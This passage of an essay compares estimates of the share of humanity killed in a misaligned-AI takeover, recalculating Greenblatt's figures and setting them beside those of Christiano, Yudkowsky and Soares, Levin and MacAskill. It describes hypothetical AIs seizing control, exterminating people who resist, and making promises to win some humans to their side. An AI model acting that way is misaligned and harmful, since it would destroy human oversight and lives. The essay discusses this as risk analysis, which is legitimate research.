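Greenblatt does not derive the 35%, but combining his other numbers gives almost the same figure. Excluding cases where everyone dies, the average share of people killed is about 16% from industrial expansion and about 21% from the takeover. An AI's desire to kill people might add 3%. If these causes are independent, the share of people who survive all three is 0.84 × 0.79 × 0.97, or 64%, so 36% die.

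### Changing one number

A reader who commented on Redwood Research's notes accepted most of the reasoning but put the chance that an AI would have even a small reason to spare people at no more than 10 to 15%. The reader gave about 1% to preferences learnt in training, 1% to rewards from humans in other branches of the universe, and 5 to 10% to dealings with aliens.

We can put this figure into Greenblatt's estimate and leave everything else alone. In his own figures, the chance that the AI has no reason to spare people is 15%, which is also his chance of extinction from industrial expansion, since he expects such an AI to let everyone die. If *m* is the chance that the AI has some reason to spare people, and the three causes of extinction are independent, the chance that humanity survives is

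*m* × 0.96 × 0.95

The other two numbers are the chances that humanity avoids extinction from an AI's desire to kill people and from the takeover itself. If humanity survives, 65% of people live, as in Greenblatt's estimate.

| Chance that the AI has some reason to spare people | Chance of extinction | People dead on average |
|---|---|---|
| 85% (Greenblatt) | 22% | 50% |
| 50% | 54% | 70% |
| 15% (the reader's upper figure) | 86% | 91% |
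| 10% (the reader's lower figure) | 91% | 94% |

Changing this one number is enough to bring Greenblatt's estimate close to Yudkowsky and Soares's view. No other number in the estimate matters nearly as much. For example, doubling the chance that the takeover itself kills everyone, from 5% to 10%, would raise the total chance of extinction by only about four percentage points.

The calculation may exaggerate the difference, since an AI with no reason to spare people might also have no interest in rapid expansion. In Greenblatt's figures, only three-fifths of the cases where expansion kills a large share of people end in extinction. If that fraction stayed the same with the reader's figure, the total chance of extinction would be between 50 and 60%, still more than twice Greenblatt's estimate.

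The 50% row also matters for Greenblatt's own view. He told a commenter that an AI had a roughly 50% chance of being kind enough to want people alive, and that he relied even more on trade with others who would give the AI something in return for keeping us alive. Without that trade, he would therefore put the chance of extinction close to 54%. The difference between that figure and his actual estimate depends on aliens or distant humans whom nobody has observed.

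### Estimates by other people

Greenblatt had given slightly different figures in an earlier LessWrong discussion, where Christiano also gave his view. Two more estimates appeared in 2026, one by John Clark Levin, who replied to Greenblatt's notes, and one by MacAskill, in a discussion of Hutchinson's (2026) essay *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* Longtermists think the effects of our actions on the very distant future matter a great deal.

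| Who | If this happens | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | An AI takeover | About a 50% chance that most people die |
| Greenblatt, earlier figures | A takeover by misaligned AI | 40% chance that over half of people die; 20% chance that over 99% die |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | A takeover by misaligned AI | About a 25% chance of extinction; about 50% of people dead on average |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Companies rush to build superintelligence | Extinction nearly certain; no number |
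| Levin, 2026 | An AI takeover | About 89% of people dead on average |
| MacAskill, 2026 | AI disempowers humanity, with or without a takeover | Over 50%, and maybe 80% or more, that the species survives past 2100 |

Christiano's 50% comes from two other guesses, a 22% chance of a takeover and an 11% chance that most people die because of one. He has also said the chance of billions of deaths in a takeover is more like 50% than 99%.

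The online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone than that it keeps anyone alive. Part of the disagreement with Greenblatt is over what counts as death. Soares thinks most people would call it death if an AI scanned their brain, destroyed their body and sold the scan to aliens, whereas Greenblatt would not if the person later ran as an upload and accepted it on reflection. But Greenblatt says his numbers would hardly change if he counted everyone uploaded without consent as dead, so most of the disagreement must be about what the AI would want.

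Levin's figures cover every future with superintelligence, including those without a takeover. He gives a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo. His 89% follows if every takeover leads to one of the last two outcomes and about half of people die in the 8% case. The last two outcomes total 37%, and 29 plus half of 8 is 33, which is 89% of 37.

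This leaves out takeovers in which hardly anyone dies. If such takeovers made up 10 of Levin's 63 percentage points, the average for all takeovers would fall to about 70%. His estimate is therefore less pessimistic than it looks when compared with Greenblatt's, although he expects far fewer cases in between.

Levin argues that few possible takeovers would kill about half of humanity, and compares them to airliner accidents. Most accidents kill nobody, and about half of those that kill anyone kill everyone on board. Few combinations of speed and angle would leave about half the passengers alive. Levin thinks that a superintelligence able to kill four billion people could probably kill eight billion, and that human defences would hold until they suddenly collapsed. He also expects people to fight back if an AI's industry started making the Earth uninhabitable, which would give the AI a reason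 to exterminate them.

The comparison is useful but probably too simple, because passengers share one cabin while people live on every continent. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europeans, so a disaster can kill an intermediate share of a large population. But the plague had no intentions, and an AI's intentions could change the death toll. An AI trying to exterminate people would keep going after half of them had died, while one that only wanted to disable an army might stop long before then.

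A commenter on Hutchinson's essay, Linch, also found it implausible that about 35% of people would die, and thought a death rate below 5% or above 95% more likely. This is compatible with Greenblatt's average of about 35%, which could result if 35% of the takeovers that humans survived as a species killed nearly everyone and the rest killed almost nobody.

MacAskill's figure is the most hopeful in the table, but it is for the survival of the species, not of the people alive now. The species would survive even if an AI kept a million people alive and let the other 99.99% die. Like Greenblatt, MacAskill argues that sparing humans would take few resources, and he adds that only a small fraction of AIs would need to care. An AI might also keep promises it had made to get some humans on its side. His figure is conditional on AI disempowering people, which is broader than a takeover because people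 could consent to it, and he expects most people to be fairly content in most such futures.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

Nobody making these estimates has a track record in predicting AI takeovers, because there haven't been any. Weather forecasters can check whether it rained on about 30% of the days when they gave a 30% chance of rain. These estimates can't yet be checked against outcomes, and a takeover might leave no survivors to check them.

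Greenblatt and Christiano do not claim much precision for their estimates either. Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative. Christiano says that he has not thought about the question very much, and that he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after without having learnt anything new.

Greenblatt and Christiano both arrived at about 50%, but their agreement is only weak evidence for that figure. They reason from many of the same considerations, including slight kindness from the AI and trade with other civilisations, so a mistake about those would probably affect both estimates.

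The separate steps are still useful because it is hard to know what two people disagree about when they give only totals, such as 50% and 90%. With Greenblatt's steps, a reader can see that they differ from him mainly over whether an AI would have any reason to spare people. New evidence about what AIs value could then change the estimate, even though nobody can test the total.

### Whether the difference should change what people do

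Greenblatt thinks moderate disagreements about these numbers should seldom affect anyone's decisions. In his view, it should make little difference whether a takeover would kill 25% of people on average or 90%, or whether the chance of extinction is 10% or 90%. In any case, humans would lose control of their future and probably much of what they could have achieved. Levin agrees that the difference matters little for most people's decisions.

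This is convincing if the choice is between preventing a takeover and doing nothing, but less so if more people would die as a result of the prevention effort. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose AI under human control would prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived, so that delaying it by a year would mean 60 million more deaths. Suppose also that using that year for safety work would lower the chance of a takeover by one percentage point.

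If a takeover killed 90% of people, the delay would save 72 million lives on average, more than would be lost because of it. If a takeover killed 25%, the delay would save only 20 million. Greenblatt's average of 50% gives 40 million and Levin's 89% gives 71 million, so on these assumptions Levin's estimate would support the delay and Greenblatt's would not.

The example strongly favors AI by assuming it would end all deaths at once, which is unlikely. It also gives no weight to future generations or to people's wish to govern themselves. Someone who cared enough about either would choose the delay under both estimates, and Greenblatt probably has such people in mind. But many people care most about whether they and their families will live, and for them the difference between 25% and 90% matters a great deal.
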